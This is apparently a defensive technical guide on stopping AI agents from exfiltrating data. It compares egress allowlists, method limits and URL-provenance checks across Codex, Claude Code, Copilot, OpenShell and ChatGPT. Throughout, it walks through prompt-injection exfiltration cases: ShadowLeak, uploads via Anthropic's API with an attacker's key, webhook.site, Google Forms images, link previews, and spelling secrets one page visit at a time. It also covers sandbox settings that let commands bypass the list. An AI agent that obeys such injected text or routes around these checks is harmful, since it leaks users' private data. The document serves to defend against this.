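NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), a marketing page, recommends permitting GET requests to an API while blocking POST and PUT requests that could carry data out. This is sound advice against uploads, but a GET request can also carry data in its URL. Many servers accept URLs of about 8,000 characters, and an access key easily fits in one. A file of a million characters would need about 125 requests, so a cap on the number of requests would hinder bulk theft but not the theft of a key.

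In the second row of the table, the leak is fairly harmless because only the tax authority learns the bank balance. The same leak would be serious if outsiders could read what the approved host receives. Rules on paths and query values reduce the data a URL can carry, but they only suit sites whose addresses follow a known pattern, and they would block nearly everything in general web research. Anthropic accepts that any sandbox that allows outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read.

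GET-only rules also block some legitimate reading, such as downloads by Git, the standard program for managing versions of code. Git downloads over HTTPS by sending a POST to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` (named for the server's role, since the server uploads the code). NVIDIA's sample rules allow POST on that path. The exception doesn't allow Git to send code to the server, because Git uses a different path for that.

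GraphQL, a query language that some web services use, causes a similar problem because programs usually send both requests to read data and requests to change it by POST to a single path. OpenShell can inspect the contents of these requests and allow only those that read data.

In every product, rules that restrict HTTP methods depend on decrypting the traffic. Codex's local proxy has a GET-only mode called "limited", which Vaughan says disables SOCKS5 because the proxy can't tell whether traffic in an encrypted tunnel is read-only.

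### Defaults in current products

Codex and Claude Code each come in a version that runs on the user's computer and one that runs on the company's servers. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a copy of a project and proposes changes for a person to review, in what GitHub calls a pull request. OpenShell is a container for other companies' agents. Their defaults are as follows:

| Product | Network access by default | Preset list | Can it limit methods? | What happens on a block |
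|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | Off while the agent works | Optional, 71 domains for code and packages | Yes, to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Request fails |
| Codex, local | Off | None | Yes, in limited mode | Asks for approval under the usual settings |
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox off; once on, the list is empty | None | Not with the built-in proxy | Usually asks the user; refuses under a strict setting |
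| Claude Code, cloud | On for listed domains | Package sites, code hosts, cloud platforms | No such setting in its documentation | Request fails |
| Copilot cloud agent | On for listed domains | Package sites, container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads | Documentation covers domains and paths only | Request fails, with a warning in the pull request |
| OpenShell | On for listed pairs of program and destination | Default policy built around Claude Code | Yes, along with path and query | Request fails, with a log entry |

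Only Codex starts with the network off. In its cloud version, however, setup scripts run with full internet access and can use the firm's stored secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, but a malicious package installed during setup could already have stolen one.

The preset lists suit programmers. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed about 200 entries for Claude Code, including `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`. Outsiders can publish content or receive data on many preset domains. The office assistant needs none of the preset domains, so it should start from an empty list. Codex offers that option, and users of Claude Code's cloud version can get it by unticking "Allow package managers". OpenShell's preset is too narrow for some users. According to a preview version of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, it fully covered Claude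 Code but didn't cover Codex, so Codex couldn't contact OpenAI's model when running under it.

#### Traffic that the list doesn't cover

The domain list often applies to fewer programs than its users might assume. GitHub states that Copilot's firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment. Similarly, Claude Code's local sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers or the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. The tampered postmark-mcp package was an MCP server, so neither product's list would have applied to it. The firm can close this gap by running the whole agent, with its MCP servers, inside a container whose only way out is the proxy.

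In Claude Code's cloud version, GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy at every access level, so the agent can still reach GitHub when a user sets network access to "None". For most requests, the proxy can reach only the repositories attached to the session, but it can push code to any branch of them unless GitHub's branch rules forbid it. Connectors to outside services also bypass the allowlist, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Adding an access key for a host also opens that host, even if it isn't on the list.

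#### Settings that undo the list

Codex's local version has separate settings for network access and the filtering proxy. If only network access is on, commands can reach any host, so a firm that allows network access should turn on both.

Claude Code asks the user when a sandboxed command tries to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist. The user can approve the host for the session or permanently. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the sandbox allows unlisted hosts without asking, so the list doesn't limit unattended work unless `strictAllowlist` is on. That setting blocks unlisted hosts in every mode.

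The model can also see the blocked host in the command's output, and may then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, where no list applies. If the user has a rule that lets curl run without a prompt, that rule also approves the second attempt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes this option. By default, Claude Code starts even when the sandbox can't run, and the `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents that.

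#### Reporting a block

Copilot's warning is a good model for the office assistant because it includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who finds an unfamiliar address has a reason to search the project for injected text. OpenShell also logs the program and the reason for the refusal. NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product that uses OpenShell, prompts an operator to approve or deny each unlisted destination as the request arrives, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. Answering a prompt is quicker than editing a policy, but the operator has to judge the host name while the agent waits.

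A firm with many projects also has to decide who may add entries. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes controls that let organisation administrators choose the firewall's settings for every project, add entries that apply everywhere, and stop individual projects from adding their own. By default, each project's administrators still control its settings and can turn the firewall off. In Claude Code's cloud version, an organisation cannot apply one list to all of its members' environments. The closest substitute is a shared environment with its own list, but members have to select that environment unless the organisation makes it the default.

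## Rules for the URLs an agent opens or displays

A short domain list works for the office assistant, which needs the same few sites every month, but not for a research agent, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of tampered agents, calls domain lists impractical for search tools that need many different sources. OpenAI adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking.

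An allowlist entry for a domain permits too much, because it covers every URL on the site, even if the model has written private data into the URL. User approval of a tool is even broader, since one approval of "web search" covers every URL the agent will open. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports that even detailed logs often shorten URLs, which can hide data at the end. Software can't easily detect disguised data either, because ordinary websites often put encoded text in their URLs.

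Newer checks therefore cover the whole URL and where it came from. If a URL existed before the agent read any private data, nobody can have built it from that data.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox. The friendly email about a restructuring that OpenAI reproduced came from the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the "compliance service" in the email was the attacker's server. The agent took an employee's name and address from a genuine message in the mailbox and leaked them by opening a URL that contained them. The attack works even if the user never opens the email, and the interface shows no sign of the leak.

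The agent refused Radware's direct requests, and when it found a URL suspicious, it searched the web for the address instead of opening it. Later versions of the email got it to open the URL, but sometimes without the data. The researchers succeeded by having the agent disguise the data first and presenting this as a security measure. Radware reports that this worked in every repeated test, compared with half the time in OpenAI's tests. The wording or the model may have differed between the tests, but either rate is far too high for a tool that reads people's mail.

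ChatGPT already had a URL check, `url_safe`, which restricted the images it displayed, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research opened. The requests also left from OpenAI's own servers, so an egress proxy at the user's firm would not have seen them, and only OpenAI could add the missing check. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

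### OpenAI's test: is the address already public?

In January 2026 OpenAI published an account of the check that ChatGPT now uses, along with a technical paper. It works in five steps:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the URLs of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. The agent tries to open a page or load an image.
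3. Software compares the full URL with the crawler's records.
4. If the URL is there, it loads automatically.
5. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

The test works only if the crawler is independent. If the crawler also collected URLs from users' chats, an attacker's URL containing a stolen customer number could enter the records after one failed attempt and pass the test on the next.

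The check assumes an attacker who can get the agent to read their text, can read a web server's logs, and wants to extract data without the user noticing. OpenAI promises only to prevent data from leaking unnoticed through the URL itself. A page whose URL passes may still contain false claims or injected instructions.

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it covers page visits in its Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, which ShadowLeak exploited. When Safe Url stops a request, ChatGPT may show the user the information that would be sent and ask for confirmation. This is more useful than showing only the URL, because a customer number disguised in a URL looks like any other string of characters.

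The test requires an exact match, so it also blocks many harmless requests, such as those for parcel-tracking pages, newsletter links with a code for each reader and documents shared by private link. A crawler is unlikely to have found these addresses.

### What public addresses can still give away

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI in early 2023 that attackers could leak data from ChatGPT through URLs. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. His main concern is that an attacker can use many public pages to spell out a secret. If a site has 36 pages in the crawler's records, injected text can assign one to each letter and digit and ask the agent to visit them in the order that spells the secret. Every URL passes the check, and the attacker can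 still read the secret from the server's log. Rehberger notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this weakness.

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that sent personal information out of an earlier version of ChatGPT, one character per URL. That version opened at most ten URLs per prompt, so the attack could send only ten characters at a time.

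If the attacker has N recorded pages and the agent opens k of them, the log can reveal up to k × log₂N bits. An eight-digit customer number contains about 27 bits, so an attacker with 36 pages needs six visits to get it, and one with 10,000 pages needs two. A cap on visits therefore hinders only bulk theft, as with GET requests.

Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit doesn't reach the server, or forbidding the agent to open the same URL twice in a session. If an attacker has the agent leak a secret by opening one page per character, either rule would hide repeated characters. But the attacker could publish a separate set of pages for each position in the secret, which takes only 80 pages for an eight-digit number. Rehberger accepts that some leakage would remain, and he hasn't tested whether OpenAI already applies either rule. Limiting how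 many pages of one unfamiliar site the agent may open in a session would probably help more, though an attacker could use several sites.

He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers won't know about the check and will build features without it. This has happened before. OpenAI added `url_safe` in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it for a time, and Deep Research later had the gap that Radware found. The old check was also too permissive where it did apply. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger got past it with an address on Microsoft's cloud storage, where any customer can receive data.

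#### Reading only stored pages

OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. In this mode, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. This defeats the alphabet trick because the attacker's server gets no record of which pages the agent read.

Turning on Lockdown Mode considerably limits what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be missing or out of date and that ordinary answers may not show images. Deep Research and agent mode don't work at all. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, and a connected app may still send data out. Injected text in a page stored before the lockdown could also still distort the answer.

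### Anthropic's test: has the address already appeared?

Anthropic sells developers a tool that lets Claude retrieve web pages. A developer can give the tool a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in one request. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an entry for northgate.example also covers its subdomains, and an entry can name part of a site, such as northgate.example/delivery. Anthropic advises developers to write entries in plain Latin letters because characters from other alphabets can look like Latin ones.

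The tool applies a second rule even if the developer sets no domain list. Claude can only open a URL that has already appeared in the conversation, and not every appearance counts. The newer Chinese edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, gives these defaults:

| Where the URL has appeared | Can Claude open it? | Can the developer change this? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Yes | Yes |
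| Results from tools that the developer's own program runs | Yes | Yes, for each tool |
| Earlier web searches and fetched pages | Yes | Yes, for each of the two tools |
| Only in Claude's own text | No | No |
| Only in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | No | Only by repeating the URL in a user message |
| Only in results from Anthropic's code execution tool or its connector for MCP servers | No | No |

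If injected text tells Claude to add the firm's bank balance to a URL and open it, the tool refuses, because the finished URL has appeared only in Claude's own text. Anthropic doesn't need a crawler to enforce this rule, which also works for URLs that no search engine has indexed. The tool also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters and URLs that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the key came from the user or the system prompt. A bank balance doesn't look like a key, so this last check wouldn't catch it.

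#### Three ways around the rule

Claude may have another tool that repeats its words. For example, if Claude can run code, it can print a URL that contains private data and then open it, because the printed text counts as a tool result. Developers can prevent this with the `url_sources` setting, which either excludes results from listed tools or accepts results only from those tools. Listing the accepted tools is safer, because a tool added later doesn't count until the developer lists it.

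User messages can also contain text the user didn't write, because many programs paste outside material into them, as the developer Simon Willison pointed out in September 2025. If the office assistant's software puts a supplier's email into a user message, Claude can open any link in that email. The sender can't put the firm's bank balance into a link without knowing it, but can include a separate link for each letter and digit, and the ones Claude opens could reveal the balance.

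Willison (2026) describes the most serious gap, which Ayush Paul found in the rule that let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website with a notice that AI assistants had to enter the user's name to get in, and a link for each letter. Each link led to another page of links, so Claude could spell out the name one click at a time. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

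Neither of Rehberger's suggestions would have stopped Paul, because every URL in the chain was new. OpenAI's test would have been harder to get past this way, because the crawler would have had to record the pages first.

Anthropic has since stopped Claude's chat product from following links inside fetched pages. The tool still accepts such links by default in developers' own programs, but developers can make the same change by accepting URLs from web search results and not from fetched pages. The agent then can't go from Northgate's home page to its price list unless a search also returns the price list.

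A developer can also limit the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. Anthropic's tool normally returns a stored copy of a page if it has one, so a repeated visit may never reach the server. This caching resembles Rehberger's first suggestion, but Anthropic describes it as a way to improve performance and says its behaviour may change, so it isn't a reliable security measure.

### One look-up under three tests

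Suppose someone at the firm asks when Northgate delivers, and the model adds the firm's customer number to the URL of Northgate's delivery page. The table compares a list of approved domains that includes northgate.example, a check that the URL is publicly known, and a rule that allows only URLs the user supplied. In the last row, an attacker uses the order of visits to spell out the number.

| Requested address | Approved domain | Publicly known URL | URL supplied by the user |
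|---|---|---|---|
| northgate.example/delivery | Allows | Allows, if the crawler has found it | Blocks, unless the user pasted it |
| northgate.example/delivery?customer=48213907, built by the model | Allows | Warns or blocks | Blocks |
| The same address, pasted by the user | Allows | Warns or blocks | Allows |
| outsider.test/delivery?customer=48213907 | Blocks | Warns or blocks | Blocks |
| A recorded page at outsider.test that stands for one digit | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

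The request in the second row is harmless if Northgate issued the customer number, because Northgate already has it. If the model had added Fenwick Labels' quote instead, the request would be a leak, but the domain list would treat both requests the same way. The public test and the check for the user's own URL both distinguish an ordinary address from one the model has built, but neither can show that sending Northgate its own customer number is fine.

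Products combine these tests. As far as Embrace The Red can tell, ChatGPT treats a URL the user types as safe for that chat, even if the crawler has never seen it, so the pasted address in the third row would load. That seems right for a link the user chose, but pasting in a whole email presumably approves the links in it too.

The office assistant should keep its domain list, because it needs few sites and the last row of the table describes a real risk for a tool that can read the firm's mail. An agent that searches the whole web needs one of the other tests, and is much safer if it has no private data to leak. A firm that needs both kinds of work can run them in separate sessions and pass only the question to the research agent. Most firms can't run a crawler, but they can record which URLs came from the user or a search engine and check each request against that record.

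### Images in the agent's answer

All of these tests would fail if the software applied them only to tool calls, because an agent can also cause a request by writing an answer. Many chat programs display answers as web pages, and a model can include an image by writing its address in Markdown, a simple formatting language. When the program displays the answer, the user's browser contacts the image's server to get the picture. If injected text has led the model to put the firm's bank balance in that address, the server receives the balance. The request comes from the user's browser, so it doesn't pass through the agent's egress proxy.

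Websites can prevent this with a content security policy, a set of rules that the site sends along with each page. The browser enforces it. For the office assistant's chat page, the policy might be:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.office.example
```

Here `'self'` means the site that sent the page. The browser will load images only from that site and images.office.example, and scripts and other material only from the site itself. If an answer includes an image from outsider.test, the browser blocks it before contacting the server, so no data is sent there. In effect, this is a domain allowlist for what the model displays. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to fix the image leak in Bing Chat, which Rehberger had reported to the company.

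A content security policy has the usual weaknesses of a domain list, including approved sites where outsiders can collect data. Willison describes two cases. The email program Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. In a test attack, an injected instruction got Superhuman's AI to send the contents of dozens of emails to the attacker's form, because requesting an image address there was enough to submit the data. Salesforce's policy still listed an expired domain. Researchers from Noma Security registered it and received customer contact details from Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a separate check on links that the agent writes.

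A strict allowlist can also break useful programs, such as a small one that an agent writes to display live exchange rates. In an experiment, Willison (2026) ran such a program in a sealed part of the page under a content security policy. When the policy blocks a site, the page shows a prompt that lets the user add the site to the list.

A content security policy protects only the pages the site sends with it. If the assistant's answer also goes out by email, the reader's mail program decides whether to load the images. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. A recipient allowlist would not block that address. But the messages could contain outside images, which, when the user opened the message, could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files. A send wrapper can prevent this by removing images from mail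 the model writes or by sending plain text. The policy also doesn't stop the user from clicking a link in an answer, so links need their own URL test.

### Link previews

Chat services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram often open a URL as soon as somebody posts it, so that they can show a title and picture under the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how this can leak data. Injected text gets the agent to write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the URL, and the chat service opens the link without a click. The data reaches the attacker even if the message goes to an approved channel with only staff in it.

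Programs can usually turn link previews off for the messages they post. In Slack, a program does this by setting both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false, as Willison (2024) notes, crediting Rehberger. The firm's send wrapper should add these settings, because the model could omit them. OpenClaw, an agent that people use through messaging apps, had previews on by default in Telegram when PromptArmor examined it. To turn them off, its owner has to add `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram part of its settings file. PromptArmor would like chat services to let users turn previews off for a single channel, which would protect every agent that posts there.

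Even with previews off, a colleague might click a link in a message. The wrapper can apply its URL test to the text of every message and remove any address that fails. For the office assistant, it would keep only links that the user supplied and links to fixed pages on the list.

Chat services differ and change their defaults, so the firm should test previews much as it tests DNS lookups. The assistant posts a link to a made-up page on the firm's own domain, and nobody clicks it. If the server's log shows a request for that page, some program is still opening links automatically.

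## Allowed domains where outsiders can publish or receive data

In the attack on Superhuman, the approved image host, docs.google.com, also hosted the attacker's form. An allowlist entry names a domain, but the firm usually wants to trust only one account there. This makes no difference for northgate.example, because only Northgate can put anything on it. But when unrelated customers or the public can publish or receive content on a domain, an entry meant for one account covers all the others too.

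*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that decides which operations a coding agent's programs may carry out. It gives the example of a package install and a data leak, which look alike to a system that doesn't check the domain. Checking the domain doesn't distinguish them if both contact the same one, as when one agent downloads a package from npm and another publishes stolen data there as a package.

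### What an outsider can do there

| What an outsider can do | Typical services | How injected text can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish content the agent reads | Code hosts, package registries, shared documents | The agent picks up more instructions or installs a harmful package |
| Receive content the agent writes | Online forms, public code projects, package registries | The agent posts private data where the outsider can read it |
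| Rent a name under the domain | Cloud storage, rented servers | The agent sends data to the outsider's server, which matches a wildcard |
| See records of use | Model APIs, file hosts with download counts, request-logging sites | The agent's requests show up in the outsider's account or in a public counter |

Many services belong in several rows. PromptArmor points out that an attacker can get an agent to upload data to a public GitHub project, and can also store new instructions there for the agent to read during the attack. Vetting the software that connects to GitHub doesn't solve this. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, a sound connector can still load a project's introductory file that somebody has tampered with.

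Anyone with a free npm account can publish a package, so a registry the agent needs for downloads can also receive data from it. Publishing requires a login, but the agent may find one on the user's machine, or the attacker may supply one in the injected text. A rule that allows only GET requests blocks this kind of upload but not a Google Forms submission, which can be made with a GET request.

An entry for `*.azure.com` has the same problem as `*.amazonaws.com`, because anyone who rents a server on Microsoft's Azure can get a name ending in `.cloudapp.azure.com`. Amazon's storage service also accepts addresses with the customer's storage name in the path instead of the hostname, so an entry for the bare storage host allows every customer's storage even without a wildcard.

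An outsider can extract private data through an allowed domain without receiving any content. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages used to open anything on huggingface.co, a public site for AI models, without asking the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the site counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could publish files there, use injected text to choose which ones Claude Code fetched, and then work out the private data from the download counts. Each request was an ordinary page retrieval on an approved domain. GitLab rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, and Claude Code version 2.1.163 fixed it.

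### Files sent through Anthropic's own API

An API lets programs use a service directly. Each customer has a key, a secret string that identifies the account a request belongs to.

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger looked at the domains that Claude's code-running tool could reach by default. Anthropic called the setting "Package managers only", but the first entry was api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger put instructions in a document that got Claude to save a user's most recent chat to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account with his own key. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and nothing prevented further uploads.

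Rehberger reported this on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one by mistake. Meanwhile, Anthropic's documentation advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

The weakness was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the launch, describes a user who connects a folder of property documents and then uploads a file with hidden text. Cowork sent a loan estimate to the attacker's account without the user having to approve anything. That test used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Opus 4.5 resists injected instructions better, but in another test it leaked customer records the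 same way.

In its May post, Anthropic says the proxy worked as designed. It checked the destination, found an approved host and let the upload through. Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, since an attacker can use every function that an approved domain offers. Anthropic couldn't simply delete the API's entry because Cowork needs the API to work.

Instead, Anthropic added a decrypting proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent's code from the user's files. The proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the token that Anthropic issued to that machine for the session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers, whereas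 the virtual machine has a record of its own token.

Other developers may be able to avoid the problem. If the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, the code inside usually doesn't need to reach the model's API.

### A request-logging site on Antigravity's default list

Google's code editor Antigravity has built-in agents that can open web pages in a browser. In November 2025, its default list of permitted sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The site is useful for testing software, but attackers can also use it to collect stolen data.

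PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a user asked the agent to follow an online guide that contained instructions in one-point type. The agent gathered code and passwords from the user's project, put them into a webhook.site address and opened it. A user could miss this because Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review.

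Google's response was mostly a warning. Antigravity tells new users that agents can leak data, and PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew about the risk, so it published without reporting the flaw first. Willison (2025) quotes another researcher, who had reported a leak through images in Antigravity's answers the week before and said Google had classed it as intended behaviour. After reports like these, Google began publishing a list of Antigravity's known issues, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded!*

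Editing the allowlist would be better than relying on the warning. Cowork needed its API entry, but hardly any coding job needs webhook.site, which shows strangers the requests it receives. Removing webhook.site would have barely affected users, though PromptArmor also found three other leaks that didn't involve the browser.

### How often approved domains defeat a list

Web developers ran into this problem a decade ago, when they used the domain lists in content security policies to keep attackers from running their own scripts on a page. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched about 106 billion pages in Google's index and found 26,011 different policies. They looked for approved domains that would still let an outsider run code. On some of these domains, whoever requests a script can choose part of its text. Others host AngularJS, a popular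 programming library that carries out instructions written into the page.

| Policies | Number | Attackers could get past them for any reason | List included an unsafe domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Those meant to stop inserted scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Those without the most obvious mistakes | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The 94.72% figure overstates the problem with domain lists, because 87.63% of the policies meant to stop inserted scripts also permitted scripts written directly into the page, which made the list almost irrelevant. The last row is a fairer measure because it covers only developers who avoided such errors, and about two in five of them still approved a domain that defeated the policy. These figures are minimums, since an automatic search can't find every unsafe address.

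Of the 15 domains that developers approved most often, 14 were unsafe. The ten domains most useful to an attacker were enough to defeat 68% of all policies, but fixing those ten would have changed little, because the remaining domains would still have defeated 66%. The length of the allowlist mattered much more. Very short lists were quite safe, but at the median length of 12 entries, the researchers could get past 94.8% of policies.

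Weichselbaum and colleagues studied scripts that run in a page, not data that leaves an agent, so their percentages don't apply to agents. But developers make the same mistake with agent allowlists when they approve a domain for one purpose and thereby allow everything else it offers. One of their ten worst entries, `*.googleapis.com`, is also on Claude Code's cloud preset.

#### Agent presets

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for agents. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, adapts Claude Code's cloud preset into a fixed list of 205 domains and uses it as the network rule in its high-security policy. The list is a sensible starting point for an experiment, but the 2016 results make one of that length hard to trust.

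OpenAI prints the preset for Codex's cloud version in full, so anyone can sort its 71 entries. At least 27 of them, or 38%, belong to services on which outsiders can open an account and publish something:

| Kind of service | Entries in Codex's preset | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosts | bitbucket.org, github.com, githubusercontent.com, gitlab.com, launchpad.net, ppa.launchpad.net, sourceforge.net | 7 |
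| Package registries | cocoapods.org, crates.io, hex.pm, maven.org, npmjs.com, npmjs.org, nuget.org, packagecloud.io, packagist.org, pub.dev, pypi.org, pythonhosted.org, rubygems.org | 13 |
| Container registries, which host packaged programs | docker.io, gcr.io, ghcr.io, quay.io | 4 |
| Cloud and office services | azure.com, google.com, visualstudio.com | 3 |

This sorting is based on what each service is for, not on attempts to leak data through it. It also assumes that an entry covers subdomains. Otherwise the preset would be of little use, because npm serves its packages from registry.npmjs.org. Limiting Codex to GET requests closes most of the upload routes in the table, but not Google Forms or download counts.

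### Narrowing an entry to one account

Where the service puts the customer's name in the host, as Azure's storage service does, the firm can approve that exact host. On GitHub, every project shares github.com and the owner's name is in the path, so the entry needs a path rule. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* explains that an entry for Copilot's firewall can be a full URL, which limits traffic to that scheme and host, and to that path and anything below it. An entry for `https://github.com/northgate/` would cover only Northgate's projects. It's safer to include the final slash, because prefix matching would otherwise also accept `/northgate-copy`.

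Browsers are starting to get similar rules. Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* demonstrates a feature in Chrome 152 and later that can let a web page reach one path of an API but not another on the same host. That could suit the office assistant's chat page. However, Weichselbaum and colleagues found that a redirect on any approved domain could be used to bypass path rules in content security policies.

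Neither kind of rule works for Anthropic's API, because all customers use the same host and paths, and only the key identifies the account. The firm could block the path for file uploads, but an ordinary chat request sent with the attacker's key could also carry data to the attacker.

#### A private package mirror

A firm can take the public registries off the allowlist by running a mirror, its own server that keeps copies of packages. The agent installs packages from the mirror and has no connection to npm, so it can't publish there. GitHub's instructions use a private package host as the example.

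The mirror should refuse uploads from the agent and supply only approved packages. If it fetched any package on request, injected text could still influence what the mirror requested from the public registry, and perhaps the registry's download counts. An agent that needs a new package has to wait for approval, and the mirror doesn't protect against a harmful package that somebody approved by mistake.

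#### Keys that the proxy controls

For an API, the proxy has to control which key is sent. *proxy agents* (2026), a blog post about running agents in sandboxes, notes that a firewall entry for api.anthropic.com allows any model, operation or credential. The sandboxes it describes use placeholder keys, as Claude Code's experimental setting does.

Placeholders don't help against the attack on Cowork, which used the attacker's own key, so the proxy must also reject or overwrite any key already in the request. Cloudflare supports such a proxy for its sandboxes, and its sample program adds a secret to requests to github.com. The sample copies the request's other headers unchanged, so an attacker's key under a different header name would stay in the request. A safer program would delete every header that can carry credentials before adding the firm's own credentials, and refuse requests with a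 key in the URL or body.

To test this, the firm can open a second account with the service and use its key to send a request from inside the sandbox. The proxy should refuse the request or direct it to the firm's main account.

#### Tenant restrictions

Some large cloud providers let a firm limit its traffic to its own tenant, which is its separate area within the service. With Microsoft's tenant restrictions, the firm's proxy adds a header listing the permitted tenants to sign-in requests, and Microsoft blocks sign-ins to any others. Google has a similar header for its office services. Amazon lets a firm attach a rule to its private connection to Amazon's services, so that requests can reach only storage and other resources that belong to the firm's organisation.

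A check at sign-in doesn't cover a form that people can submit without signing in. It may also miss a token that the attacker obtained in advance and put in the injected text, unless the service checks the tenant again when the data arrives. The firm also has to make an exception for each supplier whose files it reads, which may let the agent write to the supplier's tenant too.

### The right account, the wrong data

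Restricting the account doesn't restrict what the agent sends to it. If the proxy always uses the firm's own GitHub key, injected text can still get the agent to copy the customer list into one of the firm's public projects. The post about sandboxes notes that a firewall can't distinguish a public project from a private one. The firm can prevent this kind of leak by giving the agent a key that can't write to public projects or create new ones.

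Checking the content of each request helps less. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that has to upload a status report. When a sandbox blocked its network access, they observed no harm from attacks, but the agent's completion of ordinary tasks fell to 6 out of 8 in one set of tests and 12 out of 24 in another. They then added a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests for the agent. Uploads worked again, but when an injected instruction added secrets to the report, the secrets were uploaded to the approved service too.

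A filter that searched the uploads for complete lines containing secrets did not break any of the ordinary tasks. Two attacks in the larger set got past it by sending the secret value without the start of its line. The tests were small and used tasks the researchers wrote themselves, but filters that have to recognise a secret usually fail this way.

It's easier to use a fixed format that leaves no room for other data. A status report could consist of a task number and either "passed" or "failed", and the program that sends it could reject anything else.

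### Judging a proposed domain

Suppose Northgate starts keeping its invoices in Azure's storage service, and Fenwick Labels keeps its prices in a Google spreadsheet. Somebody at the firm proposes two new allowlist entries for the office assistant. The questions below extend those PromptArmor recommends asking about a domain.

| Question | `*.blob.core.windows.net` | `docs.google.com` |
|---|---|---|
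| What does the job need? | Files in Northgate's storage account | One spreadsheet |
| Does the firm trust the company that runs the domain? | Yes, Microsoft | Yes, Google |
| Can an outsider get a host name that matches? | Yes, any Azure customer can | No |
| Can an outsider publish there? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an outsider receive data there? | Yes, in their own storage account | Yes, through a form |
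| Does the service accept an outsider's key? | Yes | Yes, though a public form needs none |
| Can an outsider see records of use? | Yes, in the logs of their own account | Yes, a form's owner sees every answer |
| What would limit the entry to one account? | Northgate's exact host | The path of Fenwick's spreadsheet |
| Decision | Approve the exact host, for GET requests only | Refuse the domain |

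Both proposals pass the question about who runs the domain, which is probably the one that most people would ask.

For the invoices, the firm replaces the wildcard with a specific hostname such as `northgateinvoices.blob.core.windows.net`. Any Azure customer can register a similar name, so somebody should confirm the exact one with Northgate by phone, as they would a bank account number. As long as Northgate keeps that name, outsiders can't see the assistant's requests or receive files from it. Northgate can still read whatever the model writes into the URLs, just as it can with requests to its own website.

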